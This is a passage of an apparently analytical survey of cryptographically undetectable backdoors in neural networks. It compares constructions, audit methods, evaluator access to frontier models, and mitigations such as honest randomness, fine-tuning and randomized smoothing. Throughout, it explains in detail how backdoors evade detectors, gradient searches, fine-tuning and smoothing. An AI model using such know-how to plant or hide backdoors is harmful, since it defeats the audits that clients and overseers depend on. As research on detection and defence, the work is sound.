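Choudhary and colleagues attack models of the kind people download from public repositories such as Hugging Face. They start with a trained image classifier and change only the fully connected layers at the end, which turn image features into a score for each category. The changes include a component along a secret sparse direction. The trigger is a pattern that alters each pixel by at most 24 of 255 brightness levels and pushes the features along that direction, towards a category the attacker has chosen.

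The construction supplies the missing baseline by adding random Gaussian noise to the weights. The clean reference is the original classifier with this noise, and the backdoored model is the original with the same kind of noise plus the secret component. An auditor who has the original weights can subtract them, but telling the two models apart is then exactly the sparse PCA problem. If sparse PCA is hard, detection is hard even for this auditor.

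For a network with several fully connected layers, the proof switches on the secret component one layer at a time. If an auditor's advantage at each step is at most ε, the total advantage over L layers is at most Lε. As with the 2022 ReLU construction, the theorem shows only that the advantage tends to zero, which Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge is a weaker guarantee than negligible advantage.

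#### Is the noisy model a fair comparison?

Choudhary and colleagues argue that a detector has to approve the noisy reference if the noise is too small to change the classifier's answers, because such noise doesn't add a backdoor. In their tests, the noisy and original models agreed on between 97.2% and almost 100% of images, and their accuracy differed by at most 0.24 percentage points.

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, reply that training would not naturally produce weights with added noise. Honest providers have no reason to add noise to a finished model, so if the noise leaves traces, an auditor could reject every model that has them without rejecting many honest ones. An auditor who has the original model can compare the files and see that someone has changed the weights. The theorem shows that the auditor can't tell whether the change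 is harmless, but a cautious client could refuse the model anyway.

#### The tested backdoors are too strong for the proof

A larger problem is that the experiments don't satisfy the theorem's assumption that θ is much smaller than k√(log d/m). As before, θ and k describe the secret direction, but θ is now relative to the added noise. The number of weights in a column is d, and the number of altered columns is m. For ResNet-18, one of the tested networks, d = 512, k = 22 and m = 10, so the limit is about 17. According to the paper's appendix, θ was between about 9,200 and 25,600. For the other two architectures, θ exceeded the limit by a factor of several hundred.

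Choudhary and colleagues call their values compatible with the theorem because θ/k did not increase with the width of the layer. That condition concerns how θ should grow as networks get larger, so meeting it does not make the theorem's guarantee apply to a particular network in which θ is already far too large.

The excess is large enough that an auditor who has the original weights and knows the noise level can easily detect the backdoor. With noise alone, the squared changes to the ten ResNet-18 columns add up to about 5,120 times the noise variance, give or take 100. The secret component adds at least 92,000 times the variance on average. The test takes a fraction of a second. This calculation is not in the paper, but it uses the paper's figures.

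An auditor without the original weights can sometimes rely on an accuracy test instead. The table compares the noisy reference with the backdoored model, with results averaged over ten runs. CIFAR-10 contains images of everyday objects, SVHN house numbers, and GTSRB traffic signs. ConvNet is a small convolutional network, and ViT is a vision transformer.

| Dataset and model | Reference accuracy | Backdoored accuracy | Trigger success, reference | Trigger success, backdoored |
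|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 80.0% | 74.1% | 0.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 1.8% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 97.5% | 97.3% | 18.8% | 99.6% |
| SVHN, ConvNet | 90.9% | 85.2% | 29.0% | 75.5% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 0.9% | 80.4% |
| SVHN, ViT | 96.9% | 95.5% | 0.4% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB, ConvNet | 88.6% | 80.8% | 12.4% | 75.0% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 2.8% | 60.8% |
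| GTSRB, ViT | 98.0% | 97.6% | 1.2% | 70.8% |

The same trigger rarely succeeds on most of the reference models, which shows that the secret component works. But it also lowers the accuracy of the ConvNet and ResNet-18 models by 5.7 to 9.1 points. The reference accuracies vary by only about half a point between runs, so a client who knows what such a network normally achieves would often notice the drop. The vision transformers lose at most 1.4 points, so they would be harder to detect this way.

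#### What the detectors found

Choudhary and colleagues also ran three published detectors on ten backdoored and ten reference models in each of the nine settings. For each category, Neural Cleanse searches for a small change that moves images into that category, and it flags the model if the change for one category is unusually small. FeatureRE looks for triggers in the network's internal features, and UNICORN searches both the images and the features.

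Averaged over the settings, Neural Cleanse flagged 33% of the backdoored models and 34% of the reference models. FeatureRE flagged nearly every ConvNet, with or without a backdoor, and no other models. UNICORN did slightly better, flagging 31% of backdoored models and 17% of reference models. Choudhary and colleagues summarise these results as a mean advantage of 0.12. They average the absolute difference between the two flagging rates in each setting, which is rarely zero even for a useless detector. With ten backdoored and ten reference models per setting, a detector that flagged each model at random with 30% probability would have a mean advantage of about 0.16.

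The theorem can't explain why the three detectors failed, although the failures were presented as an illustration of it. The theorem doesn't cover the tested models, and simpler tests would expose many of those models as backdoored. The results show only that these three detectors are poor at finding this kind of backdoor.

### Directions that the network has already learned

Eggen and colleagues avoid an artificial baseline by comparing the backdoored model with the distribution of models that ordinary training would have produced, even though nobody can describe that distribution. They also hide the backdoor differently, by altering weights near the output to strengthen an internal direction that already separates two of the classifier's categories, such as "deer" and "horse". They then compute a change to the image that pushes it along that direction. The altered weights fit into the existing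 output layer, so the architecture stays the same.

They conjecture that, for some settings, no practical test could reliably tell the strengthened direction from one that became strong through training alone, but they prove nothing about detection. They say they have no well-defined range for the strength of the change, only the intuition that it should be small. Their concluding discussion mentions a formal proof "in the idealised setting", but the relevant proof is the 2022 one for random networks, and they acknowledge that it doesn't carry over.

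The conjecture also rests on a different kind of difficulty from sparse PCA, where the auditor doesn't know where to look and the search takes too long. Eggen and colleagues concede that an auditor could estimate their secret direction, because it depends on the boundary between two categories. A classifier with ten categories has only 45 such boundaries, so the auditor could check them all. The difficulty is that the auditor doesn't know how strong each direction would be in a clean model.

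A client could gain that knowledge by comparing the model with clean ones. Eggen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the client lacks the data, expertise or computing power to train any. That assumption may hold for a large commercial model, but they trained their own clean models with only five passes through the data, starting from publicly available weights. An auditor with similar data could train several and measure the normal range.

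The experiments used ResNet18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images: blood cells, skin lesions and tissue samples. In each of 16 tests, the attacker tried to make the model mistake one chosen category for another. Averaged over the tests, the trigger succeeded on 93% of images with the backdoored models and 53% with the clean ones.

The effect of the altered weights on triggered images varied widely. In one blood-cell test, they raised the vision transformer's error rate on these images from 0% to 89%. In a test on tissue samples, the rate was already 96% in the clean model and rose to 100%, so the trigger was an ordinary adversarial example that worked almost as well without the backdoor. Overall accuracy on unaltered images fell by at most 3 percentage points for the vision transformer, but by up to 9 for ResNet18.

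The evidence on concealment comes from two detectors. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all 16 tests, where success meant naming the right target category in at least half of the runs. Eggen and colleagues report that SmoothInv, which tries to reconstruct a trigger from a single image, did not defeat the attack either. They also tried pruning, fine-tuning, both together, clipping large weights and adding random noise to the weights, but these methods are ways of removing a backdoor and don't test whether an auditor could notice it. They write that earlier studies usually rely on such tests alone, but those studies did not claim to approach the cryptographic standard, which covers every efficient test.

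### The four approaches compared

The table lists what each group compares its backdoored models with, what it assumes, and how far it has tested the result.

| Work | Clean baseline | Assumption | What is proved | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Trained networks that the honest provider also obfuscates | iO and pseudorandom generators exist | Computational undetectability | No real network |
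| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | None for concealment; hard lattice problems for the value of the key | Statistical undetectability, with an advantage of up to about √(m/n) | One embedding network for small clothing images, and single random layers |
| Choudhary and colleagues | A pre-trained classifier with added noise | Sparse PCA is hard | Computational undetectability, with an advantage that tends to zero; the tested models fall outside the proof | Three architectures on three image datasets |
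| Eggen and colleagues | Ordinary trained networks, whose distribution is unknown | No practical test can recognise the altered weights | Nothing; undetectability is a conjecture | Two architectures on four image datasets |

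## Which inspections does each kind of backdoor defeat?

Whether an inspection succeeds depends on what the inspector wants to find out. A bank deciding whether to accept Snoogle's classifier only needs to know if it contains a backdoor. A prosecutor who wants to show a court what the backdoor does needs a trigger input. A security team that wants to know everything the attacker can do needs the backdoor key.

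*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) similarly distinguishes between detecting a backdoor, eliciting a single trigger, and reconstructing the rule that determines which inputs are triggers. Reconstruction matters because blocking known triggers doesn't stop an attacker who can make new ones.

### What each backdoor hides

Someone who reads the weights can detect the signature backdoor by noticing the verifier, but they can't find a trigger input without forging a signature. They can't recover the signing key either, because it would let them sign as many trigger inputs as they liked. They do get the rule that Kaneko describes, because the public verification key is enough to recognise a trigger.

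The RFF backdoor is hard to detect, which makes its key hard to recover. Anyone who recovered the key could confirm it from the half-integer pattern in the random vectors. In an honest model with enough features, practically no vector as short and sparse as the key produces that pattern, so recovering the key would reveal the backdoor. Finding a trigger input for a given original is equally hard, because the difference between the two is the key. An auditor can easily find other changes of the same length that flip the label, but these are not evidence of tampering because honest RFF models have them too.

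The weights contain the key, and only a lack of computing time prevents the auditor from extracting it. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a polynomial number of vectors contains enough information to distinguish the hidden pattern from plain Gaussian data.

### Language models whose triggers nobody can find

In 2024, Draguns and colleagues described backdoors in language models that they called "unelicitable". As Eggen and colleagues summarise the claim, no polynomial-time algorithm can find an input that triggers the backdoor, even with full access to the weights. Cryptographic functions built into the model provide this protection. According to Kaneko, the attacker has to write these functions directly into the weights, so the attack requires control of the finished model and can't be carried out by corrupting the training data alone.

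The claim covers only finding triggers, which is different from detecting the backdoor. Eggen and colleagues note that the construction is not fully white-box undetectable, so an auditor who studies the weights might notice the cryptographic part, as with the signature backdoor.

The distinction matters in practice because evaluators often test language models by red-teaming, which means searching for prompts that make a model misbehave. If the claim holds, even a skilled red team would miss such a backdoor, and access to the weights would help only if the team examined how the model was built instead of searching for prompts. Releasing the weights publicly would let many more people look, but none of them could trigger the behaviour.

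### Inspections that use only queries

Measuring accuracy on held-out data detects neither backdoor, because their undetectability proofs cover efficient tests like this one. The test is still worth running, since some of the experimental backdoors in deep networks lowered accuracy by up to 9 percentage points.

A more determined tester might choose queries to try to trigger the backdoor. Suppose the attacker uses a signature scheme with 128-bit security, which means that the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A tester who sends a million queries a second for a year sends about 3 × 10¹³ of them. If each query counts as one step of the best attack, the chance of success is about 10⁻²⁵. A million such testers working for a million years would raise it to about 10⁻¹³. They couldn't speed up the search by checking guesses on their own computers, because query access doesn't give them the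 verification key.

Random changes to an input soon flip its label in a model with the RFF backdoor, but they also do so in an honest RFF model, so a tester can't use these flips to detect the backdoor.

Suppose the bank can query both Snoogle's model and the original classifier from which Snoogle made it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no efficient tester can find an input on which the two disagree, even with unrestricted queries, although a single such input would expose the backdoor. If the bank also has both models' files, comparing them would reveal the added verifier immediately.

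With the RFF backdoor, there is no original model to compare against, because the tampering happens before training. The closest substitute is a model trained honestly and separately on the same data. The two models will disagree on some inputs, especially near the boundary between the two answers, but so will any two honestly trained models that used different random numbers.

### Inspections that use the weights

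An auditor with the weights can compute the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input alters the output most. Following the gradient usually finds adversarial examples much faster than querying does. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give this as one of the main reasons for letting auditors see inside a model.

Gradients don't help an auditor find a trigger for a signature-based backdoor. The verifier rejects every input the auditor can produce, so small changes to the input don't change its output, and the gradient through it is zero. The auditor could get a nonzero gradient by replacing the verifier's sharp thresholds with smooth ones. But following that gradient to a trigger input would amount to forging a signature, and the scheme's security rules out any efficient way of doing that.

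Following the gradient in an RFF model soon flips the label, but this also happens in honest models, and the search is extremely unlikely to find the key. If a change to the input misses the key by a distance r, the features reverse only partly, with a correlation of exp(−2π²r²), which falls to one half at a distance of about 0.19. For a key of length 20 with 100 nonzero coordinates, the region within 0.19 of the key makes up about 10⁻²⁰³ of all changes of length up to 20, even if the auditor already knows which coordinates the key uses. Outside that region, the key's effect soon fades and the scores look like those of an honest model.

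Casper and colleagues also recommend that auditors change the values inside a network directly, since some failures, including backdoors, are easier to find this way than by searching for inputs that cause them. With the signature backdoor, an auditor who has found the verifier can set its output to "accept" and see the answer bit determine the model's output. The prosecutor would then have a demonstration that needs no trigger input. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers only what someone can achieve by choosing inputs. The same approach should work in principle on unelicitable language models, provided the auditor can find the right place to intervene. In an RFF model, reversing the sign of every feature reverses the answer whether or not the model has a backdoor, so this test doesn't reveal one.

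Spectral tests, such as the one by Tran and colleagues, are statistical tests that look for traces of corrupted training data. They miss both backdoors because neither one changes the data.

Other tests examine the weights. A verifier built from logic gates has weights such as 1 and 2, and the lattice version has large whole numbers. A histogram might show these among the irregular decimals of a trained network. In the RFF model, no efficiently computable statistic of the weights can reveal the key if the lattice assumption holds. The 2022 backdoor for ReLU networks lacks this protection at its published strength.

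The best way to find the signature backdoor, which Eggen and colleagues call "easily discoverable", is to read the architecture for parts with no obvious purpose. But the auditor must see the whole program. Ngo and colleagues ran their verifier as a separate component next to the neural network, so an auditor who received only the network's weights would have examined a clean model. The auditor must also recognise the verifier. This may be easy in a small classifier, but large networks contain many parts whose purpose nobody can explain, and Casper and colleagues call thorough analysis at that scale an unsolved problem.

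An auditor who reads a model with the RFF backdoor sees nothing unusual. The model's entire computation fits on one line, but an auditor who understands every step still can't tell whether the random vectors contain a pattern. Casper and colleagues argue that a thorough understanding of a model's computations can provide evidence that certain failures don't exist, but it can't rule out this backdoor.

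An auditor who has the training data could retrain the model with fresh random numbers and compare the result with the provider's version. If the provider added a verifier, the two networks will differ in structure, because the retrained one won't have it. With RFF, every random vector will differ, but this isn't evidence of a backdoor because the vectors would also differ between two honest runs. Repeating the training with the provider's own random numbers doesn't help either, because it reproduces the backdoored model exactly.

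| Inspection | What the auditor needs | Signature backdoor | RFF backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | Queries | Misses it: ordinary inputs contain no valid signatures | Misses it: accuracy doesn't noticeably differ |
| Adversarial querying | Queries | Misses it: a trigger would be a forgery | Misses it: labels flip easily in honest models too |
| Query comparison with a trusted copy | Queries to both models | Misses it: nobody can find an input on which they differ | Misses it: honest models also disagree |
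| Gradient search for triggers | Weights | Finds no trigger: the verifier gives no useful gradient | Misses it: finds only changes that honest models also have |
| Changing internal values | Weights | Can show what the backdoor does | Misses it: honest models react the same way |
| Spectral tests on training data | Weights and data | Misses it: the data contain no triggers | Misses it: the data contain no triggers |
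| Statistics of the weights | Weights | May reveal the verifier's unusual numbers | Misses it: the pattern is too hard to find |
| Reading the architecture | Weights and surrounding code | Finds it if the auditor recognises the verifier | Misses it: there are no added parts |
| Retraining with fresh random numbers | Data and training procedure | Finds the extra structure, but no difference in answers | Misses it: honest runs differ just as much |

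### Can a robustness certificate rule out a backdoor?

A robustness certificate guarantees that no change to an input, up to a stated size, will alter the model's answer. It would rule out every trigger within that size without anyone having to search for one. But an undetectable backdoor limits what any efficient certifier can do.

Suppose a certifier is a program that reads a model and either issues a certificate for changes up to γ or declines. It is sound if it never certifies a model that has an adversarial example within γ. Let p be the share of honest models that it certifies. It certifies none of the backdoored models, because they all have trigger inputs within γ. A distinguisher could therefore answer "honest" whenever the certifier issues a certificate and "backdoored" whenever it declines, with an advantage of

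p − 0 = p.

If the backdoor is white-box undetectable, p must be negligible, so the certifier must decline to certify nearly every clean model that this training procedure produces, even if all of them are robust.

A certifier can't reliably screen out undetectable backdoors even if it is allowed some mistakes. If it certifies a share p of clean models and a share q of backdoored ones, it can be used to distinguish the two with advantage p − q. Undetectability requires that advantage to be negligible, so p and q must be almost equal. A certifier that approved 90% of clean models would also approve about 90% of backdoored ones, so its approval would be no evidence that a model was safe.

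The argument applies only to certificates that cover changes as large as the key. A certificate for changes up to length 1 can be correct for a model with a backdoor key of length 20. The argument also applies to certifiers that check one input at a time, for any input on which the backdoor works.

The signature backdoor works with any training procedure, but it defeats only certifiers that rely on queries. A certifier with access to the weights can detect the signature verifier and reject the model, while still approving clean ones.

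The argument also holds only if honest models are robust. If they have adversarial examples within γ, a sound certifier correctly declines to certify them, and p is zero whether or not anyone can plant a backdoor. Honest RFF models have adversarial examples at a distance equal to the length of the key. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that models with random features have natural adversarial examples, but they cite work by De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd suggesting that networks with random hidden layers may be more resistant than most. They also note that the client can train the final layer with a method designed for certified robustness. Neither point changes the result for RFF, because random shifts as long as the key flip labels regardless of how the final layer was trained.

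A more artificial example shows that even a certifier that reads the weights must refuse to certify some robust networks. It reuses the hidden branch from the obfuscated networks but needs no obfuscation. The branch runs only if part of the input is a seed that the pseudorandom generator stretches into a fixed string. An honest provider adds the branch to a robust network and chooses the fixed string at random, so the branch almost certainly never runs. A dishonest provider generates the string from a seed it knows.

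The two networks differ only in that string. A sound certifier that approved the honest network could therefore tell random strings from the generator's output, which no efficient program can do if the generator is secure. But no client would ask for a network with a dead branch, and a certifier could refuse to certify all such networks with little loss. The open question is whether a robust training procedure that people would actually use can have a white-box undetectable backdoor.

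### What access do outside evaluators get?

Outside evaluators of advanced AI models mainly look for dangerous abilities, not backdoors, but their access determines which of these inspections they could carry out. An evaluator who can only send queries would miss every backdoor in the table. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) reports that companies often let evaluators only query a model, sometimes with a view of its written reasoning, and give them days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for instance, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to model internals, source code and training data as "highly limited", although government institutes in the US and UK and the non-profits METR and Apollo Research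 have sometimes had deeper access.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, ranging from queries with minimal information to full access to the weights with comprehensive information. They match query access to the code's "best practice" and access to the weights to its "more innovative" processes. On this reading, a company could sometimes meet the code without showing anyone the weights, for example when it makes a minor update to an existing model.

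In the autumn of 2026, some companies began to give evaluators more access. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing a finished model shortly before release was not enough, and that evaluators needed the same access as employees. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the six researchers have internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, but the company may ask them to remove certain information, including details of a model's architecture. A client relying on the published report might therefore be unable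 to check the architecture for unexplained parts.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they provided less than the employee-level access promised by Sam Altman, the company's chief executive.

Evaluators inside a company could in principle examine the training code and see where the random numbers came from. Neither queries nor weights would show this, and it is the evidence that matters for a backdoor like the RFF one. But the evaluators would have to look for it, and a team assessing dangerous abilities may have no reason to.

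In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that query access was not enough for a rigorous audit. They pointed out that no finite number of queries can guarantee how a system will behave without further assumptions, and they listed backdoors among the failures that queries don't reliably find. They also criticised Google's 2021 claim, made while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, that testing inputs and outputs would always verify a system's performance better than direct access to its source code. The signature backdoor is a strong counterexample to Google's claim if verification has to cover deliberate tampering, because an auditor can notice the signature verifier in the code but can't find the backdoor through queries.

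The 2022 constructions support Casper and colleagues' conclusion better than they support some of the reasons given for it. Gradient attacks do not find the trigger of a signature backdoor, and none of the techniques that need the weights detects the RFF backdoor.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, take a more favourable view of queries and think every auditor should have at least query access. The same query test can be used on many kinds of model, it doesn't expose trade secrets, and its results clearly reflect the system's own behaviour. They accept that queries are not always sufficient, but think full access to the training process is often unnecessary. They propose deciding how much access an audit needs by treating the audit as a statistical test and asking what evidence would make the test meaningful.

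Any efficient test that uses only queries will flag models with a signature backdoor almost exactly as often as clean ones, so the auditor needs to see the code. For the RFF backdoor, a test that uses the weights is just as uninformative, and the auditor needs evidence about how the provider generated the random numbers. Cen and Alur would often leave that part of the training process closed to auditors.

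## What protection remains when inspection fails?

Nobody can find the RFF backdoor by inspection, but a client can prevent it by ensuring that the random vectors are drawn honestly, because the attack changes only how they are drawn. Once the model is trained, the client can still alter it, add noise to its inputs, or compute each answer from the model's answers to other inputs. Each of these measures can disable some undetected backdoors.

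### Who supplies the random numbers?

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, that the provider could prove it drew them properly, or that a group of servers could generate them jointly.

If the bank supplies the numbers, Snoogle can no longer choose a key and then draw vectors to fit it. Suppose a model has 1,200 vectors with 64 coordinates, as in the main experiment by Collins and colleagues, and a key fits a vector only if their inner product is within 0.001 of a half-integer. A given key fits one honestly drawn vector with a probability of about 0.002, so it fits all 1,200 with a probability of about 10⁻³²³⁹. Snoogle could search for a key that happens to fit them all, but even a fine grid over all possible keys with 10 nonzero coordinates has fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ points, so there is almost certainly no such key. This estimate follows from the 2022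 paper's definitions but doesn't appear in the paper.

For joint generation, the servers can use a coin-flipping protocol that Manuel Blum published in 1981. Each server picks random bits and publishes a sealed version that it can't change later. The servers then reveal their bits and combine them, and the result is random if at least one server is honest. A dishonest server could force a restart by refusing to reveal its bits when the result would be unfavorable. But even a million restarts would make a usable key at most a million times more likely, and the chance would still be negligible.

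If Snoogle handed over its random numbers after training, the bank could only use them to reproduce the backdoored model. The bank would be better protected if it required Snoogle to produce all its random numbers from a 256-bit seed with a published generator, and to disclose the seed. There are only about 10⁷⁷ such seeds, far too few for any of them to yield vectors that fit a key, provided that the generator is sound and Snoogle didn't design it. RFF training never changes the vectors, so the bank could regenerate them from the seed and compare them with those in the model. Training a deep network overwrites the initial weights, so the bank would also need evidence that training had started from them.

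Interactive proofs, which let a provider convince a client that it carried out a computation correctly, could supply that evidence, but they require considerably more work from the provider than training alone. If the provider can choose the random numbers, such a proof shows only that some set of numbers produces this model from the training data. Any set of vectors is a possible Gaussian draw, so Snoogle could truthfully prove that it had run the RFF algorithm and still deliver a model with a backdoor.

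All of this assumes the bank knows which algorithm Snoogle should run. If Snoogle also designs the algorithm, it could specify a layer of fixed vectors, supposedly tuned for loan data, and hide a key in them. The bank's random numbers would not be used in that layer, and a proof of correct execution would confirm only that Snoogle had followed its own dishonest design. Goldwasser and colleagues call this case "considerably harder to handle" and leave it to future work.

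### Attacks through the random number generator

An honest provider can also have an untrustworthy source of random numbers. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, examined the generators that major machine learning frameworks use to sample data, set initial weights and perform other steps. They found that implementations differ between frameworks, software dependencies and hardware, and that a lack of statistical validation leaves room for attacks. Their tool, RNGGuard, scans a library's source code for random functions and the modules that use them. The tool helps engineers secure their own systems, but a dishonest provider has no reason to run it.

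*Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) demonstrates such an attack. By altering the bits from a library's random number generator, the attacker skews noise that should be Gaussian or changes how often extreme values occur. The attacker could also flip bits on their way to the graphics processor or disturb the computer's memory, so even numbers from a trusted source can change before they are used in training.

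The paper recommends that official benchmarks include statistical tests for the distributions that machine learning uses. Such tests should detect lopsided noise, but if the lattice assumption holds, no efficient test will detect the vectors of the RFF backdoor. To guard against that attack, the client has to know where those vectors came from.

### Fine-tuning the finished model

A client who receives a finished model often fine-tunes it, which means training it a little further on the client's own data. The usual method is gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The client might hope that fine-tuning will damage a backdoor with much less computation than training a new model would take.

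Goldwasser and colleagues show that a provider can block it completely. They call a network persistent for a loss function ℓ, which measures error, if

∇ℓ(w) = 0,

where w is the list of all its weights. Gradient descent then has no direction to move in and leaves the network as it was. Their theorem says that any network can be rewritten to be persistent for every loss function without changing any of its answers. The new network has one extra layer, its size grows by a constant factor, and building it takes time proportional to the size of the original.

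The provider makes three copies of the network, feeds them the same input, and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote:

v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 3/2.

Each v is one copy's output, either 0 or 1. Changing a single weight inside one copy changes at most that copy's vote, and the other two outvote it. In the final unit, the threshold can move anywhere between 0 and 3, or any one of the three coefficients can fall from 1 to just above −1/2, without changing the result. Because no small change to a single weight affects the output, every gradient is zero.

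The proof is about networks of perceptrons, whose outputs jump between 0 and 1. The gradients of such a network are zero almost everywhere even without the copies, which is why people don't normally train perceptron networks by gradient descent. The copies let the network tolerate large changes to any one weight. They also make the trick easy to notice, because a bank that fine-tuned the model on new data and found that no weight had moved would know something was wrong.

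The signature backdoor can survive fine-tuning. The verifier rejects every input that the client can use for fine-tuning, so if its last unit is a ReLU or a threshold, its weights have zero gradients and stay the same while the rest of the network changes. Goldwasser and colleagues say that most natural versions of their construction behave this way.

#### What the theorem leaves out

The proof only covers changes to one weight at a time. Changing one weight in each of two copies can change the majority. The proof also assumes that the loss depends on the weights only through the network's answers, so the theorem doesn't cover the many training programs that use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step regardless of the answers.

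It also doesn't cover distillation, in which the client trains a new network to imitate the old one's answers. Distillation should work well against the signature backdoor, for the same reason that queries can't detect it. No efficient method can find inputs on which the backdoored model's answers differ from the original classifier's, so the new network learns from the same answers a clean model would have given. Resetting and retraining the layers that contain the verifier would also remove the backdoor. But both methods need data and computing power, and the bank hired Snoogle so that it wouldn't need either.

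Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the RFF backdoor can persist through gradient descent. It survives if the client adjusts only the final layer, because the key reverses the features regardless of that layer's weights. If the client also changes the random vectors, their inner products with the key drift away from the half-integer values that reverse the features.

A client might therefore disable the key by adding a little noise to the vectors. The following estimate isn't in the paper. Suppose ordinary inputs have a length of about 1, the key has a length of 20, and the client adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.03 to every coordinate of every vector. On ordinary inputs, the new features have a correlation of 0.98 with the old ones, so most answers stay the same. But the vectors' inner products with the key change by about 0.6 (root mean square), which destroys the half-integer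 pattern. The correlation between the features before and after adding the key to an input goes from almost −1 to about −0.001, so the key works no better than a random shift of the same length.

This depends on the key being much longer than ordinary inputs. That is plausible for RFF, because the model treats inputs more than about 0.5 apart as nearly unrelated. A client who still has the training data could do better by drawing entirely new vectors and retraining the final layer.

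### Adding noise to the inputs

If the client can't change the model, it can change how it uses it. Randomized smoothing replaces the model's answer to an input by the average of its answers to many noisy copies of that input. If h is the suspect model, the smoothed model is

h̃(x) = average of h(x + t),

where t is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to models that return a score between −1 and 1, and prove two bounds.

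The first limits how much a small change to the input can alter the smoothed score:

|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − y‖.

The bound holds for every model, however maliciously it was trained. If x and y are close together compared with σ, the distributions of their noisy copies largely overlap, so the model's average outputs over those copies are nearly the same. One step in the published proof wrongly omits a term, but the overlap argument proves the bound with a smaller constant, about 0.8 instead of e√2 (about 3.8).

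The second bound limits the loss of accuracy. It assumes that inputs are spread evenly over some region and that the true score changes by at most L for each unit of distance. The average error of the smoothed model is then at most

error of h + 2Lσ√d,

where d is the number of coordinates. More noise protects against larger changes but allows more error.

#### The numbers in the paper's example

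Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with L = d^(−3/4) and σ = εd^(1/4), where ε is the error of the original model. With ε = 0.05 and d = 10,000, this gives L = 0.001 and σ = 0.5, and the error bound rises from 0.05 to 0.15. They require that the score change by no more than 1/4. The first bound guarantees this for input changes of up to about 0.033. A 512-bit signature and its answer bit can move an input by 22.6, nearly 700 times as far. The table shows the effect of more noise in the same example.

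| Noise, σ | Change to the input covered | Bound on added error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.033 | 0.1 |
| 15.4 | 1 (one flipped bit) | 3.1 |
| 348 | 22.6 (a signature and its answer bit) | 70 |

Scores between −1 and 1 can't be wrong by more than 2, so the last two rows guarantee nothing about accuracy. The better constant extends the protection at σ = 0.5 only from 0.033 to 0.16. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that drastically changing the smoothed score requires flipping a number of bits proportional to √d. This is correct for large enough inputs, but with ε = 0.05 and the published constant, the guarantee doesn't cover even one flipped bit until the input has about 9 billion bits.

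The example also assumes a very easy task. Two inputs of 10,000 bits are at most 100 apart, so with L = 0.001, the true score varies by no more than 0.1 over all possible inputs. The bank could ignore the model, always answer with the middle of that range, and never be wrong by more than 0.05. If the true score ranges from −1 to 1, L must be at least 0.02, which makes the bound on the added error at least 4σ.

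#### What smoothing does to the two backdoors

Smoothing can work much better than these worst-case bounds guarantee. If the noise has σ = 0.5 and the model rounds each noisy coordinate to the nearest bit, about 16% of the bits flip. In the basic construction, the signature covers the rest of the input, so a single flip makes it invalid. The chance that none of the 10,000 bits flips is about 10⁻⁷⁵⁰, so the backdoor stops working.

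A provider who expects smoothing can use error-correcting codes, which add redundancy so that a message survives some errors. Goldwasser and colleagues note that these codes can make the trigger resistant to noise that is small compared with the change the trigger makes. If the noise flipped 16% of the bits, the provider would need at least about 1,400 bits to encode a 512-bit signature. The provider would also have to sign something that the noise didn't alter, such as a rough summary of the application.

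Smoothing doesn't stop the RFF key at all. Adding the key reverses the score of x, and it also reverses the score of every noisy copy of x, except those very close to the boundary. The average therefore changes sign too:

h̃(x + bk) ≈ −h̃(x).

This is compatible with the first bound, which rules out a complete reversal by a key of length 20 only when σ is above 38. At a much smaller σ, the noise would already reduce the averages of an RFF model almost to zero.

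A client can choose σ and measure the smoothed model's accuracy on held-out data, since the first bound holds whatever the result. Goldwasser and colleagues cite experiments by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter in which several ordinary networks remained accurate after smoothing. Smoothing also requires extra queries. By the paper's formula, estimating one score to within 0.1 with 99% confidence takes about 1,060 noisy copies, and estimating it to within 0.01 takes about 106,000. The noise must also be genuine. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* describes an attack on randomized smoothing that tampers with the noise to manipulate the size of the change that the certificate is supposed to cover.

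### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out a further weakness of smoothing. A dishonest provider can make the model wrong throughout a small region around one chosen input. The noisy copies of that input fall in the same region, so the average of the model's outputs on them is wrong too, while accuracy over all inputs hardly changes. Snoogle could use this to have one particular customer rejected without any trigger.

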